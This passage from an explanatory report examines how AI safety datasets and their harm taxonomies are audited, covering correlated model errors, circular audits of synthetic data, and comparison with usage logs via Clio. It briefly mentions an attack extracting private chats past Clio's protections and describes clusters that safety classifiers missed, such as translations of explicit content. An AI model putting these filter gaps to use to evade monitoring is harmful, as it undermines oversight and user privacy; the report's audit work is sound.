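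Disagreements between models may also point to a missing axis, as the refusals with mixed reasons did. The woman's post is about both family and someone overriding her limits, but a model can choose only one main topic. If models repeatedly split between the same two labels, an auditor should check whether those labels belong on separate axes.

### What agreement between models proves

Even if all six models had proposed the same category, that would have been weaker evidence than six independent votes, because models learn from much of the same text and make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. The two models gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection of test results and 60% in another, in each case about double the baseline rate or more. More accurate models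 were more alike in their errors, so replacing weak models with strong ones may not make the votes more independent.

A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If n models have an average error correlation of ρ (rho), they carry about as much evidence as this many independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models acting as judges were worth only 3.51 independent judges, even when all ten agreed. That corresponds to a correlation (ρ) of about 0.21. At the same correlation, six models would be worth about three independent judges, and no number of models would be worth more than five. Using different model families or prompt styles did not eliminate the shared errors.

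*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an even stronger correlation between models' forecasting errors. It averaged 0.77 for models from three companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula, those three models count as about 1.2 independent ones. Judging and forecasting have answers that researchers can score, so these numbers may not apply to naming categories, but they are a good reason not to treat six models as six independent sources.

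Running one model several times is weaker evidence still, because a model can be consistent about distinctions that other models would draw differently. In *Who Writes the Codebook?*, Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026) had eight models label 668 workplace interviews. When a model repeated the task with its own codebook, it agreed with itself at an average of 0.76 to 0.92, depending on the model. Different models using one shared codebook agreed with each other at about 0.69.

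Agreement between models is most useful when it leads the auditor to particular items. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) used several models to label students' survey answers in pilot rounds. When more than one model kept choosing "Other" for the same question, the researchers took this as a sign of a missing category. They added codes for asking for a complete answer in one go, trying a problem before asking for help, and gaining confidence. They could read the answers behind each new code, so they did not have to rely on the models' agreement.

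When every model reports that nothing is missing, no such check is possible. The taxonomy may be complete, or the models may share a blind spot, such as a harm people mostly discuss in a language with little training data.

### Synonyms, levels and axes

Open-ended tags don't come sorted. For the prompts about reckless financial advice, a model might produce all of these:

| Relation | Example tags | What the auditor should do |
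|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | "risky investing", "dangerous investment tips" | Merge them |
| Levels | "money", "whole pension in one stock" | Put the narrow tag under the broad one |
| Axes | "financial loss", "wants reassurance" | Record them separately |

An auditor can't tell from similar embeddings which of these relations two tags have. Merging tags that appear together is also risky. InsTag's last step combined tags when at least 99% of the queries with one tag also had the other. Suppose 1,000 prompts have the tag "phishing" and 992 of them also have "intent to deceive". The rule would merge the two tags, and the scheme would lose its record of intent. But the other eight prompts, perhaps from people who train office staff, show why intent needs its own axis.

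The level of detail also depends on the model. Tamme and colleagues gave eight models the same 15 interviews on each of six themes, with the same instructions. GPT-4.1 averaged 15 codes per theme and DeepSeek v4-pro averaged 25. On workload, Claude Opus 4.8 had five codes, including one for protected time and recovery, while GPT-4.1 had three, none of them specifically for recovery. Each model wrote only one codebook per theme, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

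Codebooks with more codes did not reliably cover more of the material. DeepSeek's codebooks applied to 66% of the text units, while Claude Sonnet 5's applied to 75% with an average of 22 codes. The models also differed in which codes they classified as scales with ordered levels. For interviews about employee engagement, Claude Haiku 4.5 classified 15 of its 16 codes as scales, while DeepSeek classified none of its 27 as scales. An auditor's view of which differences are a matter of degree could therefore depend heavily on which model they used.

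A model that works with broad categories may also stop finding new ones early. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), a trained researcher divided interview material into 65 detailed codes, while a language model produced 22 and added none after the first 15 participants. Because the researcher drew many more distinctions, the lack of new codes from the model didn't mean that there were none left to find.

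As with clusters, merging labels can hide a discovery. In van Nuenen's study, one model reduced 930 labels to 70. If one of the 930 had concerned pressure over an inheritance, it could easily have been merged into family conflict. An auditor who has kept the raw tags can check some of the merges against the original prompts. "Risky investments" might combine people who want to gamble their own pension with people who want to sell a worthless scheme to others. A chatbot should warn the first group and refuse to help the second, so the auditor should separate them again.

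## What goes wrong when the data was generated from the taxonomy that audits it?

Clustering and open-ended tagging can reveal a missing category only if the dataset contains items that belong to it. A dataset may contain none if a model wrote every item to match a category already in the taxonomy. Developers like to build alignment data this way because it is cheap and lets them decide how much of each category to include. If they then audit the dataset with the same taxonomy, the audit is circular because it checks the items against the categories they were written to match.

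### How a circular audit reaches 100%

A typical pipeline has four steps:

1. The developers write a taxonomy, or have a model write one.
2. They turn each category into an instruction, such as "write 100 requests for help with fraud".
3. A model writes the items, and the developers discard any that don't match the instruction.
4. The developers label the remaining items with the same taxonomy and count them.

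Suppose one team does this with the twelve harm categories from the invented dataset and keeps 100 prompts in each. A second team collects 1,200 harmful prompts from real users. Of these, 130 fit no category: 60 ask for reckless financial advice, 40 for copyrighted text, and 30 for ways to pressure a relative into changing a will. As before, annotators put 30% of the unmapped prompts and 2% of the others in "other". Generated prompts tend to be typical examples of their category, so suppose annotators put only six of those there. With a threshold of 30, the results are:

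| | Generated prompts | Real prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Listed categories covered | 12 of 12 (100%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Prompts in "other" | 6 (0.5%) | 60 (5%) |
| Unlisted kinds covered | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| All fifteen kinds covered | 12 (80%) | 12 (80%) |

An ordinary audit reports only the first two rows, and the generated dataset looks better on both. But the two datasets cover the same number of kinds, and an auditor could discover the three kinds missing from the taxonomy only in the real one. The real dataset's larger "other" bin contains 39 unmapped prompts.

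### A safety dataset with balanced coverage

*AgentDoG* (2026) describes a model that checks AI agents for unsafe behavior, along with its training data of more than 100,000 simulated agent sessions. The data uses the same three axes as ATBench: the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the harm that followed. For each session, the pipeline samples one category from each axis and sets whether the agent will handle the risk safely. Models then plan a task and write the conversation. A set of rules and a judge model check that the session shows the chosen source, failure and harm.

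About 52% of the sessions pass quality control. The rest have problems such as broken tool calls, incomplete conversations or content that doesn't match the assigned labels. Removing mismatches makes the labels more accurate, but it can also remove evidence of a missing category. For example, none of the ten harm definitions mentions animals. Suppose the pipeline asks for a financial harm and the model writes a session in which an agent's mistake makes farm animals suffer. The check would probably discard that session as a mismatch, so no auditor would see it.

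ATBench contains 500 sessions from the same pipeline, half of them unsafe. *AgentDoG* reports a balanced distribution across all three axes, but this balance comes from how the developers sampled the categories, so it is no evidence that ten kinds of harm are enough. The category closest to a residual bin is "functional and opportunity harm", which includes some consequences "not captured by other harm categories", but it applies only when an agent fails to do its job properly.

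*Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) later adapted the taxonomy to two agent systems because different failures dominate in them, which changes what a benchmark has to cover. The paper presents these changes as adaptations within the same three axes. Researchers found the need for them by looking at new agents. A balanced count of the old sessions would not have revealed that need, whether or not the changes count as gaps in the original taxonomy.

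### Collected data can be circular too

Developers can create the same problem by filtering. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a safety dataset of images, requests and responses, started from a large pool of images and used a taxonomy of 15 harm categories to select the relevant ones. This filter could therefore have discarded harmful images that matched none of the 15 categories before anyone audited the dataset.

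In *SafetyFlow*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) used agents to build a benchmark from two million harmful texts, of which 47.6% came from existing datasets, 30.9% were generated by language models and 21.5% came from websites. For the taxonomy, they first asked a model to list every kind of harm, but the lists changed from one attempt to the next and left too much out. They then merged the taxonomies of three published benchmarks, SALAD-Bench, AIR-Bench and Do-Not-Answer.

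All three benchmarks had also contributed texts to the pool, so part of the data was bound to fit the merged taxonomy. Another agent then wrote more prompts for categories with few examples. The final benchmark has 23,446 prompts, compared with 19,885 when the team left this agent out. An auditor who sees only the finished benchmark can't tell which categories originally had few examples.

Balanced scores across a benchmark's areas can't show that it is comprehensive, because an area that nobody listed has no score. Zhu and colleagues cite the fairly balanced scores of the models they tested across the benchmark's seven broad areas as a sign that it is comprehensive. But average rates of harmful responses ranged from 12.9% for bias to 23.1% for child safety and sexual content, and even identical rates would show only that the seven areas were equally difficult.

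The training data and the test can also share a taxonomy. *AprielGuard* (2025) trained a safety classifier entirely on synthetic data, using 16 categories from SALAD-Bench. The developers chose this taxonomy partly because benchmark datasets were available. But if a benchmark uses the same categories as the training data, a high score on it can't reveal a harm missing from both.

### How Simula compares generated and real data

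Simula, a data generator developed at Google, makes the circular comparison unusually easy to see. Davidson, Seguin and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation*, start with a short description of the dataset they want, such as stories about cats. A model then does most of the work:

1. It proposes axes, such as the type of cat, the story format and the intended audience.
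2. It expands each axis into a tree of categories, one level at a time. At each step it proposes several sets of subcategories, then criticizes them and adds, removes, merges or edits entries.
3. It combines categories from different trees, such as "house cat", "poem" and "travel enthusiast", into an instruction.
4. It writes an item and checks it against the instruction, then revises or rejects the item if it doesn't match.

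The researchers can make a chosen share of the instructions more complex before the model writes the items. For tasks with a correct answer, the model also checks separately whether the answer is right and whether it is wrong.

To measure coverage, a model reads each item alongside the full taxonomy and links it to the most relevant category. The researchers then calculate a figure they call Level Ratio Coverage for each level of the tree:

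coverage at a level = (categories at that level with at least one item) ÷ (all categories at that level)

A category counts as covered if it contains at least one item. The procedure as described also has no "none" option, so an item that fits no category could still count towards the nearest one.

Davidson and colleagues applied this measure to samples of 1,000 items from real and generated datasets. The datasets covered cyber threats, law, school math and a mix of academic subjects, and none was an alignment dataset. For each subject, the instructions for generating data came from the same taxonomy that was used to measure coverage. The real data almost always covered less of the taxonomy than the generated data did, and the full system's advantage appeared at the more detailed levels.

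They also measured diversity by the average distance between items' embeddings, which doesn't depend on a taxonomy. On that measure, the real data was sometimes more diverse than the generated data and sometimes less. The real data scored consistently lower only when the researchers measured diversity with the generator's own categories.

### Is Simula's taxonomy comprehensive?

The paper concludes that the real data misses large parts of each subject, "Assuming our taxonomies describe comprehensive coverage of the target domain". That assumption is stronger than the conclusion requires. If a category belongs to the subject and the real dataset has no items in it, the dataset has a gap, even if the taxonomy leaves out many other categories.

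The assumption is necessary for a different claim, that generated data covers more of the subject as a whole. Real data may contain kinds of item that the taxonomy doesn't list, and these don't raise the data's Level Ratio Coverage. In the invented example, the score would reflect the three categories that the real prompts barely fill but not the three unlisted kinds they contain.

Davidson and colleagues warn that each expansion of the tree risks missing a branch, such as big wild cats in a taxonomy of cats. To see how much their method misses, they compared Simula's taxonomies with ones that experts had written. Completeness is the share of the experts' concepts that have an equivalent in the model's taxonomy. The table shows the results for the three conceptual taxonomies, which depend on human judgment, unlike a list of chemical elements.

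| Expert taxonomy | Simula | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Online harmful content | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Risks of language models | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Logical fallacies | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.50 |

Repeated proposals and criticism clearly help, but Simula still missed a quarter of the experts' concepts for harmful content. A dataset generated from its taxonomy could cover 100% of that taxonomy without containing any items about the missing concepts.

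The model also proposed many relevant concepts that the experts' list lacked. For every 100 concepts in the expert taxonomy of harmful content, Simula matched about 75 and added 87 others. A generated taxonomy can therefore be much longer than an expert one and still have large gaps, so its length is poor evidence that it is complete.

The figure of 0.78 has other weaknesses. Models from the same family generated the taxonomies and judged which concepts were equivalent, and the researchers suggest repeating the test with separate models. The two expert taxonomies of harm date from 2020 and 2022, so the generator may have learned from them during training. It might do worse on a harm that nobody has written about. But the researchers didn't adjust their prompts for each taxonomy and think better prompts could raise the scores.

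These limits matter for alignment data because Google uses Simula well beyond the published tests. *Designing synthetic datasets for the real world* (Davidson and Harkous, 2026) reports that Simula supplies most of the synthetic data for Gemini's safety classifiers and contributed to ShieldGemma, a family of safety models. It doesn't describe the taxonomies used to generate that data.

### CoverSynth leaves out the questions that don't fit

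*CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison in tests of systems that search company documents. It had a model read a collection of documents and infer personas, meaning the kinds of people likely to search it, and then generated questions for those personas.

To measure how evenly a set of questions covers the personas, they used normalized entropy:

H = −Σ πᵢ log πᵢ ÷ log n

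Here πᵢ is the share of questions from persona i, and n is the number of personas. The score is 1 if every persona has the same number of questions and 0 if one persona has them all. CoverSynth's questions scored 0.98 or 0.99 on all five document collections. The team then labeled existing question sets with CoverSynth's personas. Human reference sets for three of the collections scored between 0.54 and 0.79, and synthetic sets from another generator scored 0.76 and 0.87 on the other two.

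The human questions may come from a narrower range of users, but the calculation excludes any question that matches no persona. Suppose CoverSynth infers four personas for a collection, and people have written 100 questions about it. Each persona accounts for 15 questions, and the other 40 come from auditors, a group missing from the model's list. The score is a perfect 1 because the remaining 60 questions are evenly divided, even though the list leaves out the group that wrote the most questions. Anyone checking the list for gaps most needs to read the 40 excluded questions. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they computed the score with their own personas, and they leave a test against a more comprehensive structure for future work.

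The CoverSynth paper also offers less circular evidence, a count of the document topic groups that no question touched. In a collection of company policies, the human questions missed 57% of the groups, compared with 2% for CoverSynth. This is better evidence of broad coverage because the documents existed before the personas did. CoverSynth also did worse than the other generator on a related measure for legal documents (0.76 against 0.99), so the result doesn't simply repeat the generation plan.

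### When one model writes, labels and judges

Using one model for every step can also hide gaps within a category. A model asked to write 100 requests for dangerous medical advice might write only about overdoses and mixing drugs, and nothing about extreme fasting or stopping cancer treatment. If the same model then labels the prompts, it will probably accept all 100. The count wouldn't show how little of the category they cover.

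Research on search engines shows that scores can be distorted when a system and its judge share a model. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) used one automatic judge both to reorder search results and to grade them. The judge gave higher grades than human judges did, and its ranking of the best systems no longer matched theirs. Similarly, in *Judging the Judges* (2025), a system built with the judge's own method did consistently better under automatic grading than under human grading.

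Labeling the data with a different version of the model that generated it may not prevent bias. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favored models trained on data from the judge itself, from a model related to it by inheritance, or from another model in its family. The paper studied judgments of answer quality, not category coverage, but its results are still a good reason to doubt a labeler that shares the generator's idea of what each category contains.

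### What the coverage figure does verify

A circular audit can show whether the developers carried out their plan. They may not succeed, because a model may refuse to write prompts about self-harm, or keep writing prompts about fraud when asked for privacy violations. In *AgentDoG*, nearly half the sessions failed quality control. CoverSynth planned for 32 combinations of question type and difficulty, but its 100 answerable questions filled only 28 of them for one collection and 19 for another. Developers need to know about such shortfalls, and comparing counts with the plan is the right way to find them.

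Comparing several generated datasets that follow the same plan is also fair. Davidson and colleagues compared versions of Simula this way, then trained a small model on the data and tested it on existing benchmarks. On one cybersecurity task, its accuracy rose from 40% to about 65%, close to the 70% scored by the model that generated the data, so the small model learned something useful from the data. But all the training sets came from the same taxonomies, so the experiment couldn't show what those taxonomies lacked.

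Generating data can also be the best way to fill a known gap, such as a harm whose examples are too rare or private to collect.

### Breaking the circle

Each remedy makes a different part of the audit independent.

| Remedy | What becomes independent | What remains the same |
|---|---|---|
| Use a separately built taxonomy | The categories | The generated items |
| Label with a different model | The judgment of each item | The taxonomy and the items |
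| Tag the items without a list | The descriptions | The generated items |
| Audit real data as a control | The items in the control | The taxonomy |

A separately built taxonomy can show that the generated dataset lacks a category, but only if its gaps differ from those of the taxonomy used to generate the data. Taxonomies that borrow from SALAD-Bench may share its omissions, and taxonomies written by similar models may share each other's.

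An independent scheme can also be too narrow to cover the data. In *NodeSyn*, Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026) generated test prompts about self-harm and medical advice and checked them with safety models from outside their pipeline. Those models had no suitable category for medical advice, so the team had to exclude it from the check.

NodeSyn also includes steps to make its taxonomy and prompts more realistic. A model drafted the top two levels of the taxonomy, and eleven researchers reviewed the result for completeness, among other things. The system then searched for published reports of real harms and used details from them, such as the country and the group affected, to write prompts that are less generic. But each search starts from a term in the taxonomy, so it is unlikely to find reports of a harm that nobody listed.

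Labeling data with a different model from the one that generated it mainly catches items that don't show what the generator intended. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), which concerns software for ranking job applicants, recommends using one model family to write synthetic résumés and another to score them. Otherwise, an apparent bias could reflect the scoring model's preference for its own style. ATBench's developers used four models from different families as labelers, and these disagreed about whether a session was safe in 227 of the 500 cases. But all four chose from the same categories, so their votes couldn't add a new one.

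In open-ended tagging, labelers describe each item without a fixed list of categories. On generated items, this is most useful for finding narrow categories and missing axes. If all 100 medical prompts receive tags about drugs, the auditor can request prompts about other kinds of medical advice. If every fraud prompt comes from someone who wants to steal money, the dataset can't test how a model treats people who want to protect themselves. Tagging may also find an unplanned kind of prompt that survived the filter, but it can't find a kind that the generator never wrote.

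Real data is the only remedy in the table that brings in new items. The auditor should label it with a "none" option and read the items that don't fit, instead of excluding them. Usage logs are an obvious source, though they have gaps of their own. The auditor can then build a taxonomy from the real data and use it to measure the generated data. In the invented example, a taxonomy that included every kind of prompt with at least 30 real examples would have twelve categories, nine from the original list and the three that it lacked. The real prompts would cover all twelve, and the generated prompts would cover nine, or 75%.

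## What does a comparison with real usage logs add?

A usage log records real conversations between people and a deployed model. Nobody wrote those conversations to fill a category, so a log can contain kinds of requests that are missing from both a dataset and its taxonomy. What a log can reveal depends on who used the model and how much of the log the auditor is allowed to see.

### How to compare a dataset with a log

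Most conversations in a log are harmless, while the invented dataset consists of prompts for testing safety. Its auditor would have to narrow the log down before comparing the two:

1. Draw a random sample of the log, say 100,000 conversations.
2. Have a model score each conversation for possible harm, without showing it the twelve categories, and keep the 2,000 with the highest scores. A filter based on the categories would discard unlisted harms.
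3. Label those 2,000 with the twelve categories and a "none" option.
4. Read the conversations labeled "none" and a random sample of the rest, since people and models often choose a poor label over "none".
5. Cluster all 2,000 without using the labels.
6. Compare each cluster's description with the twelve definitions, then search the dataset for similar prompts.

The search in the last step should ignore the dataset's labels, because an unmapped prompt could be under any of them. An auditor could write a one-sentence description of each cluster and have a model check all 10,000 prompts against it. Comparing embeddings directly is less reliable, since a long conversation and a one-line prompt may have different embeddings even when the users want the same thing.

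Suppose four of the clusters turn out like this:

| Cluster in the log | Covered by a definition? | Similar prompts in the dataset | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake bank emails | Yes, fraud | 300 | No gap |
| Secretly tracking a partner's phone | Yes, privacy violations | 2 | Gap in the data |
| Reckless financial advice | No | About 500 | Gap in the scheme |
| Confirming that strangers are following the user | No | 0 | Gap in both |

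The team checks the definitions for gaps in the scheme and searches the dataset for gaps in the data. It needs more prompts about phone tracking but no new category for them. The original audit would have missed this gap because privacy violations had at least 150 prompts in total. The dataset already has prompts about financial advice, but the scheme needs a category for them. The last cluster needs both new prompts and a new category.

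Labeling a usage log and a dataset with the same scheme is enough to find some large gaps in the data. *RealSWE* (2026), a study of coding agents rather than alignment data, did this with 718 real requests and 1,229 problems from two benchmarks. Sparse requests, such as "Server crashes on empty input, fix it.", made up 88% of the real requests and 7% of the benchmark problems. The scheme already covered sparse requests, so the gap was in the benchmark data, not the scheme.

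### How Clio summarizes a log

Companies that run chatbots have the most complete logs, but they also have reasons not to let people read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described how Anthropic uses a model to summarize conversations with Claude so that analysts can look for patterns without reading the originals. Clio has four main stages:

1. It extracts facets, which are attributes of a conversation. A program can count some of them directly, such as the number of turns. A model writes others, such as a summary of the task, and leaves out private details.
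2. It embeds the summaries for one facet and groups them with k-means.
3. A model reads examples from each cluster and writes a title and description.
4. It groups the clusters into broader ones, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen topics and work down to thousands.

As with any clustering of summaries, the choice of facet limits which gaps the clusters can reveal.

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 synthetic chats in several languages, working from broad categories to narrower ones. Clio built its own low-level clusters and assigned them to the broad categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that the summaries and clusters preserve a chat's main subject, but weaker evidence that Clio would discover a kind of chat missing from a list. The test supplied the broad categories, and a guessing rate of 5% suggests there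 were about 20, with almost 1,000 chats each on average. A model had also written each chat to fit its category, so probably few were hard to classify.

Anthropic has also used Clio to look for unanticipated risks. Before the 2024 US elections, its staff had Claude select conversations about politics and voting, then clustered them and reviewed the clusters. Most of the activity they removed was ordinary campaign work, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's policy already prohibited. Such a result would add no category to an auditor's taxonomy, but it would still be useful because it shows which of the listed categories occur in practice.

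In another case, Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were part of a coordinated spam operation. This harm would be hard to add to most taxonomies, because a dataset that labels one conversation at a time can't capture it, whatever categories it uses.

Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) showed that an attacker could get past its layered privacy protections and extract details from other people's chats.

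### When a safety classifier misses a cluster

Clio can also show where existing safeguards disagree with a second assessment. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, on a scale from 1 to 5. For each cluster, they compared the average rating with the share of conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so the two measures shared about half of their variation.

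Clusters with high concern and few flags are worth reading first. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit content, for example. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

Anthropic's policy already prohibited the translations, so they aren't evidence of a missing category. More likely, the classifiers had learned to recognize explicit writing but not requests to translate it. A new category called "explicit translation" would duplicate an existing rule, while adding translated examples to the training data would address the weakness.

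Disagreement within a cluster has at least four possible explanations, and someone has to read the conversations to tell them apart.

| Explanation | What the reader finds | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Weak classifier | An existing definition covers the conversations | The classifier's training data |
| Missing category | They are harmful, but no definition covers them | The taxonomy |
| Wrong concern score | They are harmless | The instructions for scoring |
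| Mixed cluster | Some are harmful and others aren't | The clustering |

The role-play cluster could easily contain both rule-breaking conversations and ordinary fiction. If 31% of its conversations broke the rules, a flag rate of 31% might be exactly right. The published averages can't rule this out.

The scoring model and the classifiers may miss the same kinds of content, so the taxonomy can be incomplete even when the two measures agree. Auditors should therefore also read a few randomly chosen low-concern clusters.

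Disagreement in the other direction can reveal definitions that are too broad in practice. The classifiers wrongly flagged résumé advice, security-related programming questions, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. None of these requires a new category of harm, but a dataset might need more harmless examples that resemble harmful ones.

### What 24 topics hid in four countries

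The most detailed comparison of a fixed taxonomy with topics found in a log uses ordinary chatbot conversations rather than safety data. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) covers 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The participants came from Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks, and donated their full ChatGPT histories, with names and contact details removed. The conversations date from December 2022 to February 2026.

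The researchers sorted every conversation in two ways. First, GPT-5 mini assigned it to one of 24 topics that OpenAI uses in its reports. Separately, without a predefined list of topics, the researchers embedded the conversations from each country, used k-means to make 500 small clusters, and merged these into 36 to 53 topics per country.

OpenAI also combines its 24 topics into broad groups. The largest group in the donated data was "practical guidance", with 28.8% of conversations, followed by "seeking information" with 22.0%. These figures don't show whether someone wants help with symptoms, prayer or making money. The clusters were more specific:

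| Cluster | Share of the country's conversations | Closest of OpenAI's 24 topics |
|---|---|---|
| Health and wellness | Brazil 9.2%, India 8.0% | Health and self-care |
| Urdu–English translation | Pakistan 7.2% | Translation |
| Current affairs | Nigeria 7.0% | None specific to it |
| Online earning | Pakistan 5.9%, India 5.7% | None specific to it |
| Self-reflection | Brazil 5.5% | Relationships and personal reflection |

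Roy Chowdhury and Garimella write that several of these clusters have no counterpart in OpenAI's taxonomy. That seems right for online earning and current affairs, which are possible new categories. But the taxonomy already lists translation, so Urdu–English translation is a finer division of an existing topic. The same goes for self-reflection. Health is hidden only when OpenAI's broad groups replace the 24 topics. An auditor who counted every unfamiliar cluster as a missing category would overstate the taxonomy's gaps.

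A finer division can still matter for an alignment dataset. A dataset with 1,000 translation prompts could have none in Urdu, and a count by topic would not show it. That would be a reason to add language as an axis, which would also reveal missing languages in other categories.

How participants are recruited can also skew a log. People who do paid tasks online are unusually likely to ask a chatbot about earning money online, so the researchers think recruiting them probably made the online-earning cluster larger. Before adding the category, an auditor would want to see it in a log from people recruited some other way.

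The clusters covered 91% to 95% of conversations in each country. The researchers left the remaining 10,000 to 18,000 conversations out of the topic analysis, saying that these were typically very short, off-topic, multilingual or full of code. Someone looking for unlisted kinds should sample them.

### A leftover bin with a meaningful name

OpenAI also sorts conversations by what the user is doing. "Asking" means seeking information or advice, "Doing" means requesting a task, and "Expressing" originally meant everything else. Because the name "Expressing" suggests a definite kind of conversation, a reader could easily mistake growth in greetings or unfinished messages for growth in emotional conversations.

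Roy Chowdhury and Garimella defined "Expressing" as sharing emotions, statements or reflections, and added "Other" for everything else. An auditor can then judge separately whether a conversation is expressive and whether it falls outside the scheme. The share labeled "Expressing" rose from a few percent to about a fifth in every country.

The model's "Expressing" label was unreliable. In a check of 194 conversations, a human reader agreed with only 35% of the model's "Expressing" labels, and the model also labeled 78% of the conversations that the reader called "Expressing". If these rates hold throughout the data, a labeled share of 20% implies a true share of about 9% (20% × 0.35 ÷ 0.78). This is a rough estimate because the check was small and relied on one reader.

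Many of the errors may come from the labeling scheme. One of the researchers read 100 "Expressing" conversations from each country and found that nearly all of them also contained a request. In one, the user listed symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does. A single label can't record both what the user discloses and what the user wants, just as it couldn't record refusals that were both disallowed and impossible. Labeling disclosure separately would remove the conflict.

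This missing axis would matter in a safety dataset. If one set of prompts tests emotional support and another tests whether the model completes tasks correctly, both may leave out a frightened person who needs an accurate answer about medication. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that risky conversations often combine an emotional need with a practical task.

### The choice of log changes the result

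Outside researchers mostly depend on public collections of conversations, which were gathered in different ways. WildChat came from people who agreed to share their chats in return for free access to OpenAI's models. LMSYS-Chat-1M came from visitors to a free demo site and to Chatbot Arena. ShareGPT contains ChatGPT conversations that users chose to publish.

*Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (Suh and Chang, 2026) applied one taxonomy to English conversations from all three and allowed a conversation to belong to several categories.

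| Category | WildChat | LMSYS | ShareGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult and illicit content | 4.6% | 10.4% | 1.8% |
| Role-play | 3.0% | 9.3% | 7.6% |
| Advice and recommendations | 29.0% | 28.9% | 57.4% |
| Arts and entertainment | 62.1% | 36.3% | 43.0% |
| Technology | 45.3% | 46.5% | 66.1% |

A random sample of 1,000 conversations from each dataset would be expected to include about 46 with adult or illicit content in WildChat, 104 in LMSYS and 18 in ShareGPT. An auditor who required at least 30 examples before proposing a category would probably propose one for this content from WildChat or LMSYS, but not from ShareGPT. Role-play would just about reach that threshold in WildChat and easily exceed it in the other two.

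Some of the difference probably comes from what people are willing to publish. Many visitors to LMSYS also came to test models, which gave them a reason to be provocative. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on the public collections, they found more attempts to probe models' limits in LMSYS and many requests for image-generation prompts in WildChat.

Filtering a log before release can remove the conversations that a safety audit most needs. A later version of WildChat had about 4.8 million conversations, but its public release has about 3.2 million after filtering for toxicity. An auditor who found no new harms in that release would have only weak evidence that the taxonomy is complete.

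Keeping only English conversations also removes more of some categories than others. In the donated Indian data, 88.6% of "Doing" conversations were in English, compared with 68.7% of "Expressing" ones. An English-only filter would therefore drop 11% of "Doing" conversations and 31% of "Expressing" ones, including many of the personal disclosures that a safety dataset may lack.

### Differences that the taxonomy doesn't record

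Suh and Chang also tested how much of the difference between logs their taxonomy captured. They removed obvious markers, such as placeholders for names, hid the chatbots' responses, and trained a classifier to tell which of two collections a conversation came from. Its accuracy ranged from 78.7% to 86.2% across the three pairs of collections, compared with 50% for guessing.

They then selected subsets in which both collections had the same number of conversations in each category and similar conversation lengths. If the taxonomy had recorded everything that distinguished the collections, accuracy should have fallen to about 50%. It fell by only 3 to 6 points, to between 74.9% and 83.2%.

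An auditor could use the same test to compare a dataset with a log. After matching the two on the taxonomy's categories, the auditor would train a classifier to tell them apart, then read the conversations it most confidently and correctly assigns to the log. Those conversations may share something that the dataset lacks and the taxonomy doesn't record.

They may also share something unimportant, such as the way people phrased requests in 2023. Matching also equalizes only the total for each category, not every combination of categories. Two collections could have the same number of role-play conversations and the same number of adult conversations, while only one contains adult role-play. A classifier could use that difference even though no category is missing. High accuracy is a reason to read further, but the auditor can't tell from it what they will find.

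HH-RLHF, the alignment dataset that Value Imprint examined, differed most from the other collections. Paid workers wrote its prompts under instructions, and some were told to provoke harmful responses. The classifier separated it from ShareGPT with 97.1% accuracy and from a 2025 collection of Arena conversations with 96.5%. Suh and Chang did not repeat the matched test for HH-RLHF, so these figures don't show how much of the difference a taxonomy would explain. Still, they suggest that an audit of HH-RLHF alone would give a poor picture of what people ask chatbots.

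### How privacy rules remove rare categories

Publishing a description of a small cluster of conversations may reveal who the users are, for example if three people in a log ask about the same unusual lawsuit. Clio therefore discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.

In *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026), requiring at least 25 conversations per cluster reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. The 3,000 conversations were synthetic, but the effect would be similar in a real log. Readers of the published clusters would not see a type of conversation that occurred only 24 times.

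Other systems use differential privacy, which gives a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record can change the published result only slightly. A smaller value of the parameter ε (epsilon) means a stronger guarantee. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, which builds a taxonomy from a log.

At each level of the taxonomy, a model reads the conversations and proposes categories freely. SHIP counts the conversations in each one, adds random noise to the count, and keeps the category only if the result reaches a threshold:

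τ = 1 + σ Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The threshold τ is set so that a category based on a single conversation passes with probability δ. With σ at 10 and δ at one in a million, τ is about 49. A category with 30 conversations would then pass only about 3% of the time.

Every additional attribute or level raises the threshold, because SHIP divides a fixed privacy budget among them. A more detailed analysis can therefore lose categories that a simpler one would have kept. Chen and colleagues used four attributes, such as intent and topic, with three levels each. Dividing the budget by twelve, instead of using it all for one attribute at one level, multiplies σ by √12, or about 3.5, and makes δ twelve times smaller. In the example, τ would rise from 49 to about 182.

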